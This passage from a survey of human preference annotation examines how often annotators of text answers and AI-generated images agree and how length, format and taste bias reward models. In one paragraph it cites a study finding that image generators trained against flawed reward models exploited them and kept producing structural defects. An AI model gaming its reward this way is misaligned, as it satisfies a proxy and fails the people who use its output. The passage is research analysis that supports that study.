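More assertive answers also tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), which could mean that confident wording impresses people or that better answers sound more confident. At the same quality rating, a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than the other models. Training on human preferences may have caused this by rewarding confidence, but the models differed in too many other ways to be sure.

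### A preference for length

Annotators in OpenAI's summarisation project also rated news summaries on a seven-point scale. They rated the first three sentences of an article higher than the summary published with it, 6.23 to 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues put the three sentences' score at 5.68, so length accounts for about four fifths of the gap.

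Annotators may be right to prefer an article's opening sentences to its published summary. When the researchers examined 20 cases where annotators had strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the published summaries lacked a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. Longer texts are often more complete. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive.

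People also differ in how much detail they want. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that length was the most common cause of disagreement in both text datasets they studied.

### Why annotators disagree about text

Both datasets contain answers to mostly real user requests. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could declare ties. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators who rated both answers from 1 to 5. Leaving aside cases with only ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

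The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |
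| Refusal for lack of ability | 4 | 4 |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what individuals want, and relatively little from careless labelling. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators. They also agreed only moderately when assigning the categories (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). The table covers only disputes, so it omits errors that every annotator missed. The more recent *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

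Zhang and colleagues also used 500 held-out pairs from each dataset to test whether reward models give two answers similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies they should. One model, trained to predict average HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when they agreed on a tie. When annotators held strong, opposite preferences, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie. Bradley–Terry reward models also treated disputed pairs much like pairs with an agreed winner.

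Majority voting contributes to the problem because it gives a three-to-one split and a unanimous choice the same label. But the problem persisted when the team trained on every individual label, probably because a reward model generalises from features like length. If most people prefer detailed answers, the model learns to score detail highly, so it scores a long answer well above a short one even when people disagree about which is better.

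The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, so that a divisive answer can have both a high mean and a high variance. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred answer about as often as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one strongly disputed pair and one other pair, it identified the disputed one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. The variance is therefore informative, but the model still chose the wrong pair more than a third of the time.

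Model judges had the same blind spot. One declared a winner in 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

### Specialist annotators and the effect of filtering

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended NVIDIA's series to 40,476 pairs of answers, judged by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in other languages to fluent speakers. Annotators chose one of six options, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

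The reported weighted kappa is 0.890, with 0.894 for science and 0.897 for programming. The team calculated these values after removing some of the disagreement, so they don't show that specialists agree almost perfectly on technical text. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept only the three labels closest to one another. It also dropped pairs on which even those three labels were more than two points apart, on a scale from −3 to 3.

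If five annotators ignored the answers and picked options at random, at least three would always choose the same side. Three labels would therefore always lie within two points of each other, and the team would keep every pair. The weighted kappa of the remaining labels would be about 0.89, the same as the published figure. With three random annotators per pair, the procedure would keep 28% of the pairs and give a kappa of about 0.83.

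The real annotators were not guessing. A reward model trained on the English part of the data chose the correct answer in 73.7% of pairs on JudgeBench, a test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same model trained on the previous dataset in the series did so in 68.6%. But the kappa isn't evidence of the annotators' reliability, and the similar figures for science, programming and general questions don't show that technical answers are as easy to judge as others.

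The trained reward models were still less accurate when the wrong answer was longer. RM-Bench, another test, pairs a correct answer with a version containing a planted error. The English reward model chose correctly 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. A reward model trained on the other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Its annotators came from a different company and its prompts were different, so either the annotators or the pairs they compared could explain the smaller drop.

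Yet the English reward model was better for training a generator. It raised a Llama model's score on the Arena Hard benchmark from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. Those scores come from a model judge, and model judges also tend to favour longer answers, so the result may partly reflect a shared bias.

The programming labels also had a validity problem. A reward model trained on them alone chose the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues note that they asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench measures only correctness. An engineer's preference between two programs is useful, but running them is a better way to find out which one works.

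### Long answers and expert judgement

Research reports written by AI systems are a harder test for human judges. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts, four with doctorates, to rank reports on computer science questions three at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed 55.0% of the time. Ties were possible, so guessing would give less than 50%, but 55% is still low for qualified people with plenty of time. Agreement in similar projects, which used different questions and systems, ranges from 68% to 84%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such preferences are good enough to rank systems over many reports, but that to judge a particular quality of a report, evaluators need to ask about it explicitly.

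The time required is a further obstacle. At the same pace, collecting as many pairs as OpenAI's summarisation dataset contains would take experts about 17,000 hours.

Judges can disagree just as much about short answers when the subject is difficult. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared marking scheme to score 360 AI replies to messages about mental health on eight factors. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across factors. If these figures are for a single psychiatrist's scores, averaging the scores of all three would raise reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The figures may be low partly because the replies came from four capable models and were similar in quality, which lowers reliability even when judges are careful.

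The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and their average scores differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Careless scoring doesn't explain the pattern. In interviews, one put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and a third stressed cultural context, so averaging their scores produces a compromise that none of them would defend.

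Agreement among experts also depends on what they are asked. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts scored 60 replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, and 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. With so few replies, the last figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared a model judge with experts on clinical answers several paragraphs long and found that more detailed instructions did not consistently bring the two closer.

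Some annotators may have no settled preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These annotators leaned in a particular direction; if their inconsistency were pure noise, removing them should rarely change the majority. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preference for the opposite one. Reward models trained on the resulting labels looked normal on standard measures.

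Text's advantage in *Align Anything* therefore probably doesn't extend to long or specialised answers. Experts agreed on research reports less often than *Align Anything*'s annotators agreed on videos (60.8%), though the comparison is rough because ties were treated differently, and nobody has compared long texts with images or videos under one protocol. People can still look up a text's claims, run its code and argue over specific sentences, as OpenAI's researchers did with summaries. Given enough time, such checks can settle a dispute over a fact, but not a disagreement between psychiatrists who want different things from the same reply.

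## Choosing the better image (ImageReward to HPDv3)

Comparing two pictures takes seconds, so image datasets soon outgrew the early text datasets. OpenAI's summarisation project collected about 65,000 preference pairs, while one image dataset from 2025 has 1.17 million. Annotators agreed on 65% of pairs in one large image dataset and 78% in another, but most of that difference comes from which images they compared.

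### Four ways of asking

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data annotation company and gave them prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Each prompt went to one annotator, who saw four to nine images and scored each from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity (whether things look as they should). The annotator also ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies, then ranked the images by dragging them into five slots that held at most two each. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the scores, and an inspector checked the work.

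Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) relied on volunteers for *Pick-a-Pic*. They built a web application in which people wrote their own prompts, got two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user judged again, until they changed the prompt. In pilot runs, this format gave better agreement than a forced choice between two images or among four. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a later version of the data with 851,293 pairs.

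For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) went back to using paid annotators, with 50 people ranking images and seven more checking their work. The annotators ranked images that different generators had made from the same prompt. In the training part of the dataset, HPDv2, one annotator ranked four images per prompt, while in the test part, ten annotators each ranked nine or ten images per prompt.

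*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extended HPDv2 with images from newer generators and good photographs from the internet. The resulting dataset, HPDv3, has 9 to 19 annotators per pair. It also includes Midjourney users' choices among four images, where each choice reflects one person's opinion.

| Dataset | Judgements | People per pair | Agreement | Accuracy of its reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
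| ImageReward | 136,892 | 1 | 65.3% between annotators | 65.1% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 583,747 | 1 (the user) | 68.0% between outsiders and the user | 70.5% |
| HPDv2 | 798,090 | 1 in training, 10 in testing | 78.1% between annotators | 83.3% |
| HPDv3 | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 (1 for Midjourney) | 76.5% "convergence" | 76.9% |

The agreement column mixes several measures. "Convergence" can't be ordinary percent agreement, because Ma and colleagues report a convergence of 59.9% for HPDv2. The ImageReward figure comes from a separate check on 778 pairs. In that check, individual annotators matched the majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than they matched each other. That should hardly be possible, so something in the check looks wrong.

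For the Pick-a-Pic figures, Kirstain and colleagues gave a scorer a full point for matching the user's label and half a point if only one of them declared a tie. They report 56.8% for random guessing. A scorer that always declared a tie would get the same result if 68 of the 500 test labels were ties. The outsiders (friends and colleagues of the researchers) did only 11 points better than random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues call their reward model, PickScore, "superhuman" because it beat the outsiders by 2.5 points. With 500 test pairs, each score has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

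### How similar the two images are

Wu and colleagues broke down agreement by generator. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a weaker model, but 65.2% of the time when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion. All of ImageReward's images came from Stable Diffusion, and its annotators agreed 65.3% of the time. The 13-point gap between the two datasets therefore disappears when the comparison is limited to pairs in which both images came from Stable Diffusion.

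The same breakdown suggests that HPDv2's training labels are much noisier than its overall agreement of 78.1% implies. Apart from photographs, the training images came from four generators: two versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and CogView2. Annotators agreed on 62% to 66% of pairs from any two of these, or 65% on average. Overall agreement is higher because the test set adds five generators, most of them weaker. Under the accuracy formula given earlier, 65% agreement implies 23% label noise, compared with 12.5% for 78.1% agreement.

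The choice of pairs also affects how accurate a reward model appears. Ma and colleagues tested several reward models on all four datasets:

| Reward model | ImageReward choices (%) | Pick-a-Pic choices (%) | HPDv2 choices (%) | HPDv3 choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

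Although the ImageReward model was not trained on HPDv2's labels, it predicted the choices of HPDv2's annotators better than those of ImageReward's own annotators, because HPDv2's pairs are easier.

Label noise doesn't explain every error. Ma and colleagues kept annotated pairs for training only if confidence in the annotators' verdict exceeded 95%. If the test pairs passed a similar filter, people hardly disagreed about them, and most of HPSv3's 23% error rate comes from the model rather than the labels. Accuracy also depends heavily on the underlying model. HPSv3 builds on Qwen2-VL, a general model that reads both images and text. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP, an older and smaller model, in the same way, it reached only 63.5% on HPDv3.

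HPSv3 also predicts a mean and a spread for each image, much like the reward model that Zhang and colleagues proposed for divisive text. This added 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and less than one point on each of the other datasets.

### Prompt match, defects and taste

Suppose a prompt asks for a red bicycle beside a blue door. One image has the right colours, but the bicycle's front wheel is detached from the frame. The other has no visible defects, but the door is green. An annotator choosing between them has to weigh the mismatch with the prompt against the visible defect, and may also prefer the lighting in one of them.

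Each project handled this trade-off differently. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than match to the prompt, unless one image matches clearly better and has only slight faults. Wu and colleagues prioritized the more attractive and less distorted image, even if the other fitted the prompt better. Ma and colleagues listed aesthetics, match to the prompt and coherence as criteria but set no fixed standard. On Pick-a-Pic, users decided for themselves.

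A written rule can raise agreement without changing annotators' tastes, because they apply the researchers' priorities instead of their own, and the reward model then learns those priorities. Defects strongly influenced choices in 2023, when Xu and colleagues' annotators found body problems in about a fifth of images. As generators make fewer such mistakes, choices should depend more on taste.

In Pick-a-Pic, users often have a picture in mind that their prompt only partly describes, and an outsider sees only the prompt. An outsider who picks a different image from the user may have looked carefully and share the user's taste, but not know what the user had in mind. The 68.0% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often two people with the same information would agree. Kirstain and colleagues take this gap in information as a reason to collect labels from users.

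### Pairs with a clearer answer

One way to see how much taste contributes is to ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on it. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) uses pairs in which one image fits the prompt and the other only looks more typical. In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat, a more familiar animal, but gets the branch wrong. Automatic measures of picture quality gave the correct and incorrect images nearly identical scores on average.

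Six annotators judged 900 such pairs. They were told to consider only the match to the prompt, ignoring beauty, realism and familiarity, and they could declare a tie. The average weighted kappa between two annotators was 0.68. ImageReward's 65.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.31 if choices were balanced, so the narrower question probably raised agreement a lot, although the pairs also differed.

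Even so, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 between pairs of annotators. Much of the spread comes from one person, whose agreement with the others averaged 0.56, while the other five averaged 0.76 among themselves. That person may have been careless or read the prompts differently. Taste can't easily explain the gap, since the instructions excluded it. Some of the images may also have been ambiguous. AI models had screened them, and a person who repeated the screening on a sample disagreed with the models on 14% of images.

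The majority of annotators usually chose correctly, but reward models trained on overall preferences did not:

| Judge | Animals (% correct) | People (% correct) | Objects (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of annotators | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 48 | 62 |
| PickScore | 32 | 34 | 31 |
| HPS v2 | 25 | 38 | 38 |

PickScore and HPS v2 did worse than chance, so they must have scored the typical image higher more often than not. Roy and colleagues designed the pairs to make models fail, so the results don't show how often these models fail on ordinary prompts. But they fit Kirstain and colleagues' observation that PickScore sometimes scored a more attractive image above one that followed the prompt better.

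*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed images that didn't match the idea behind them before asking for preferences. Language models wrote ideas for pictures, and an image generator rendered 240 of them. Three annotators checked each image, and 179 passed. Annotators then compared 160 pairs of the faithful images without seeing the text. All three agreed on 73.8% of the pairs (Fleiss' kappa 0.69). On average, two annotators agreed about 82% of the time, compared with 65% in ImageReward.

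The screening may help explain this agreement, and the pairs probably also had clear winners. Luo and colleagues had already ranked the language models using only the models' written ideas. That ranking correctly predicted the preferred image in 142 of the 147 pairs where a majority chose a winner. It could not have done so well if the images had been nearly equal in appeal. People can agree about images when the difference is large enough, even if the question is partly a matter of taste.

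### Taste or error?

People often defend low agreement by saying that tastes in pictures differ, so there is nothing to correct. Researchers' practices reflect different views on this. Wu and colleagues sometimes hired annotators who often disagreed with the checkers, if those annotators could explain their choices. Ma and colleagues asked 20 professional artists to judge 600 pairs and required annotators to match the artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set.

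That test excludes careless people, but also many careful ones. Someone guessing would pass less than 1% of the time. A careful person whose taste matched the artists' on 65% of pairs would pass 12% of the time, and one who matched them on 80% would pass 63% of the time. The 95% confidence filter then removed disputed pairs. The high agreement in HPDv3 therefore comes partly from selecting for one kind of taste.

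We also can't tell from the low agreement on images from similar generators whether annotators were guessing or had different tastes, since both lower agreement. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same annotators twice can separate these causes, but the agreement figures for all four datasets compare answers from different people.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) includes repeated judgements from one person. A representative of a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5 by how well they portrayed the community. When the representative rated images again, the weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, lower than the average agreement between different people in the experiment by Roy and colleagues. One person's ratings on a hard question can't establish a general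 rule, but they suggest that not every disagreement about images reflects a stable preference.

The same project provides the best evidence here that groups differ. It worked with the organisation in Kenya for people with vision impairments, another in Kenya for people of short stature, and a similar one in the United States. The Kenyan community with vision impairments wanted pictures to show blind students in education and careers, not just a correctly drawn braille display, to counter the belief that educating blind students is pointless.

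The researchers asked a representative of each community to rate 300 images, though one community supplied fewer. They trained a separate reward model on each set, then compared each model's scores for new images with the representative's ratings. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of image pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0 means no relationship.

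| Community | HPS v2 | The community's own reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, vision impairments | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Kenya, short stature | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| United States, short stature | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.02 means that HPS v2 put the representative's better-rated image first in about 51% of pairs. HPS v2 did poorly partly because it learned which images people prefer overall, not how a community wants to be portrayed. A general AI model prompted to rate the images did better (tau of 0.15 to 0.34), and the community models' lead over the general model was not statistically significant. The reward model gets each community's standard from a single representative, who had consulted members beforehand.

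Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, so it can be used to study individual taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most recorded choices and holds back 50 pairs per user for testing. If users depart from the majority because of taste, a personal reward should predict their held-back choices better than a shared one, but it should have no such advantage if they were just careless. Fifty pairs are too few to judge any one user, but the 31,550 pairs across all users are enough to detect an average improvement of about one percentage point.

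Differences in taste clearly explain some of the disagreement about images, but we don't know how much. Testing whether they explain most of it would require repeated judgements from many people.

### Does an averaged reward produce one style?

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward model can't represent the "multiplicity of human aesthetics". A generator trained on average preferences may give everyone the style that most people like. Xu and colleagues don't measure this, but a small calculation shows how it could happen.

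Suppose 60% of people prefer painterly images, 40% prefer photographic ones, and the images are otherwise equally good. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Take a generator that produces both styles equally often, and train it to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from its starting point. With the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best possible generator satisfies

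$$\frac{P(\text{painterly})}{P(\text{photographic})} = e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, the generator produces painterly images 60% of the time, the same as their share of the votes. This rises to 88% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$. The reward model measures the population's preferences correctly in every case, but training with a low $\beta$ amplifies a small difference in average score until the minority's style nearly disappears.

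Prompts that name a style should protect against this, if the reward model learns to follow them. But Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove many style words from HPDv2's prompts. They had good reason to, since 15% of the prompts in their source named the same artist, Greg Rutkowski, and some asked for contradictory styles. One prompt for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis became a request for a regal image of Isis, with no style specified. Annotators then had to choose between styles that nobody had asked for, and a reward model trained on their choices learns a default look.

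Pairwise choices also don't measure variety. Raising an image generator's guidance setting makes it follow the prompt more closely, but also makes its images more alike. Users of Pick-a-Pic usually preferred images made with guidance of 9 to those made with 3. Each user was comparing only two images and couldn't see the loss of variety across other users' images.

Direct evidence that generators converge on a narrow style is scarcer. Ma and colleagues used several reward models to pick the best image in each round and then generated new images from it. When they used PickScore, the colours became oversaturated, though they judged this by eye and PickScore competes with their own model. Xu and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly retrains a generator on its highest-scoring images. People preferred its images to those of the original generator 50% of the time after one round, 31% after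 two and 21% after three. Xu and colleagues blame overfitting, which is a different problem from a narrow style because even the majority was unhappy with the result. To test for convergence, researchers would have to measure how varied a generator's images are before and after training.

Xu and colleagues suggest training several reward models for different tastes, and the community models are an attempt at this. When used as filters, the community models let through 20% to 50% of the images that the representatives had rated poorly, while an untrained version of the same AI model let through 95% to 100%. The community models also rejected 10% to 31% of the images that the representatives had rated well. Their performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, and the model for the community that supplied fewer ratings was unreliable. Someone also has to decide which groups get a reward model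 and who represents them.

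## Marking what is wrong with an image (RichHF-18K and Gecko)

When an annotator rejects the picture of the bicycle with the detached wheel, the reward model receives one label for the whole picture, without the reason. It has to learn from many other pairs that the wheel mattered. Some projects therefore ask annotators to mark the fault, or to answer several small questions instead of making one overall judgement. Their results also show how much agreement depends on the form of the question, even within one medium.

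Wording alone can affect how much raters agree. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes a pilot in which crowd workers rated 200 captioned pictures on ordinary five-point scales. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07 for match to the text and 0.18 for realism, barely better than random labelling. More specific questions and answer labels raised agreement significantly.

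### Clicks, words and scores

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces RichHF-18K, a dataset of about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, most of them photorealistic, each marked by three annotators. Annotators first click on anything implausible, such as a distorted face or garbled lettering, and on places where the image contradicts the prompt. Next, they click on the words of the prompt that the image doesn't match. Finally, they score the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. The scores come last so that annotators base them on the faults they have marked.

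Annotators click on both the word and the place in the image for a wrong colour or action, but only on the word for a missing object or a wrong number.

Each click on the image stands for a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. In a square image, a disk covers about 0.8% of the picture, so a large fault takes several clicks. Each annotator's disks form a map, and averaging the three maps gives a heat map. A spot has a value of 1 if all three annotators marked it and 0.33 if only one did. When two people notice the same malformed arm, one may click on the elbow and the other on the wrist. If their clicks are more than a tenth of the image's height apart, the disks don't overlap, and the heat map shows two weak spots instead of one stronger one.

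The team averaged the three scores for each quality and counted a word as wrong if at least two of the three annotators had marked it.

The three annotators gave identical scores about 25% of the time and stayed within one point of each other about 85% of the time. This agreement is less impressive if they mostly chose middle scores, because they would then agree more often by chance. Three people choosing evenly at random from 1 to 5 would stay within one point of each other 23% of the time. If they instead chose a 3 with 50% probability, a 2 or a 4 with 20% probability each, and a 1 or a 5 with 5% probability each, they would do so 58% of the time without looking at the image. The average scores in RichHF-18K do cluster around the middle.

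Liang and colleagues report no figures for how well annotators agreed on where to click or which words to mark. They noticed that annotators marked faces and hands more than necessary. Generators often get these wrong, but people also look at them first.

### Training on the marks

The team trained a model to predict all of this feedback from an image and its prompt. The table compares its scores, and those of PickScore, with the annotators' average scores on test images (a correlation of 1 is perfect):

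| Annotators' score | Correlation with the new model | Correlation with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Aesthetics | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Overall | 0.58 | 0.20 |

PickScore was trained on people's overall choices between Pick-a-Pic images, yet its scores are almost unrelated to plausibility. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because PickScore was trained to compare images made from the same prompt, and its scores may not be comparable across prompts. But *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used reward models for aesthetics, preference and match to the prompt also failed to penalise structural defects, and that generators trained on these models kept producing them.

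The new model was worse at finding mismatches with the prompt than at finding implausible regions. Its heat maps had a correlation of 0.56 with the annotators' maps for implausible regions but only 0.21 for mismatched ones. It found 34% of the words that annotators had marked as wrong, and 61% of the words it flagged were ones they had marked. Liang and colleagues suspect that the mismatch labels are noisy, since it is unclear where to click when an object is absent.

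One of the two main uses of the predictions was to filter training data. The researchers had the generator Muse make eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the image with the highest predicted score if it passed a threshold, and trained Muse further on the images they kept. In a blind comparison on 100 new prompts, six annotators found the retrained model's images more plausible 52% of the time and less plausible 17% of the time. Muse was not among the generators behind RichHF-18K, so the predictions were also useful for a different kind of generator.

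To repair an image, the RichHF-18K team turned the predicted heat map into a mask, had Muse repaint the masked area several times, and kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility. The published examples look better than the originals, but the paper doesn't measure how often a repair succeeds.

### Four questions about the same images

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares RichHF-18K's word marking with three other question formats. Its benchmark, Gecko, has about 2,000 prompts. Half come from existing datasets, and half test particular skills such as counting, colour and spelling. Each of four generators made an image for every prompt, and three annotators answered in each format.

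An image from RichHF-18K shows how the forms differ. Its prompt was "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse", and its annotators marked "two", "watering" and "greenhouse" as wrong. Under the RichHF-18K rules, the wrong action also calls for a click on the image, but the wrong number does not. Gecko's annotators never judged this image, but the same three faults would give roughly these results:

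| Form | What the annotator does | Result for the cats |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Rates the match to the prompt from 1 to 5 | One number, perhaps 2 or 3 |
| Word by word | Marks each word as matching or not | 4 of 7 words match (57%) |
| Yes/no questions | Answers questions generated from the prompt | Yes to cats and roses, no to two, watering and greenhouse (40%) |
| Side by side | Picks the image that matches better | A win or a loss, depending on the other image |

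The word score is higher than the yes/no score because "in" and "a" count as much as "watering".

Agreement varied with both the form and the prompts. These are averages of Krippendorff's alpha over the four generators or, for side-by-side choices, over the six pairs of generators:

| Form | Prompts from existing datasets | Prompts testing skills |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.66 | 0.73 |
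| Rating | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Side by side | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that itemised forms are more reliable. Small questions leave less to interpretation because annotators don't have to decide how serious a missing greenhouse is. Part of the gain may come from averaging the score over many answers, which partly cancels out random mistakes.

The low figure for side-by-side choices is harder to interpret. Variety among the items raises alpha for ratings, as in *GenAI-Bench*, but a side-by-side choice may be between two images that match the prompt equally well. When Zhao and colleagues had experts judge Chinese paintings, the experts agreed more on comparisons than on ratings.

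Annotators disagreed most on long prompts. Among prompts from existing datasets, those with high agreement averaged 54 characters and those with high disagreement averaged 173. Prompts that required special knowledge ("a bottle of Irn-Bru") or used vague terms ("a futuristic sculpture") also led to disagreement. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which annotators had agreed in the other three forms, alpha for the side-by-side choices rose from 0.45 to 0.47 on existing prompts and from 0.55 to 0.62 on skill prompts. However, a benchmark filtered this way omits some of the things people really ask for.

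### Which generator comes out ahead

On the prompts that tested skills, all three forms that score one image at a time gave Muse the highest average and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four generators, the lowest. On prompts from existing datasets, the order depended on the form:

| Generator | Word by word | Rating | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
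| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored significantly better than Imagen on ratings and word marks, but significantly worse on yes/no questions and side-by-side choices. One reason may be that annotators marking words chose "unsure" in 44% of ratings for Imagen but 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, for the same prompts. A developer who used only one form of annotation would have seen a clear result and had no reason to doubt it.

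### What the extra detail costs

RichHF-18K took about 3,000 hours for about 54,000 forms (18,000 images with three annotators each), or about 200 seconds per form. Gecko took 2,675 hours for about 108,000 forms, an average of 89 seconds per form. Marking words took about 30 seconds longer than giving a rating.

A choice between two images yields at most one bit of information. Marking seven words as right or wrong yields at most seven bits, and in practice much less, because most words are right and faults tend to occur together. If an overall choice takes ten seconds, an annotator could make 20 of them in the time it takes to complete one RichHF-18K form. Overall choices may therefore be the better use of money for ranking a few generators. Their advantage shrinks as the number of generators grows, because comparing every pair of ten generators takes 45 choices per prompt, while assessing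 each generator separately takes only ten assessments. A program that repaints faulty parts of an image, however, needs their locations, which overall choices don't provide.

### Newer generators

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had the same six annotators use several forms on images from newer generators, including FLUX.2-dev. The study used 30 prompts and three generators for each type of fault.

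| What annotators judged | Form | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Visual defects | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| Visual defects | Painting over the defects with a brush | 0.82 |
| Lettering in the image | Yes/no: is the text correct? | 0.63 |
| Lettering in the image | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.81 |
| Lettering in the image | Marking each word | 0.89 |

For lettering, the yes/no question did worst. Newer generators often get a sentence almost right, so annotators answering yes or no have to decide whether one wrong letter spoils it. Annotators also lacked the knowledge to answer some questions. When asked whether images showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named character, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. This fell to 2.5% when they saw three reference pictures beside the image.

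The brush result needs more caution, because the alpha of 0.82 compares how much of the image each person painted, not where they painted. Two people could mark different hands and still count as agreeing perfectly. The share of the image painted is also a poor measure of how bad a fault looks, since a six-fingered hand may cover half a percent of the picture. In a later test with this measure, every generator scored at least 0.995 out of 1, and Eldesokey and colleagues suggest that visual defects are largely a solved problem in recent generators.

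Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Where, What, Why, and Importance*. Their 112 annotators drew boxes around faults in 30,096 images from four generators, two of which Eldesokey and colleagues had also tested. The annotators found visual defects in 59% of the images, and only 25% had no fault of any kind. The work took 1,085 hours, or about 130 seconds per image.

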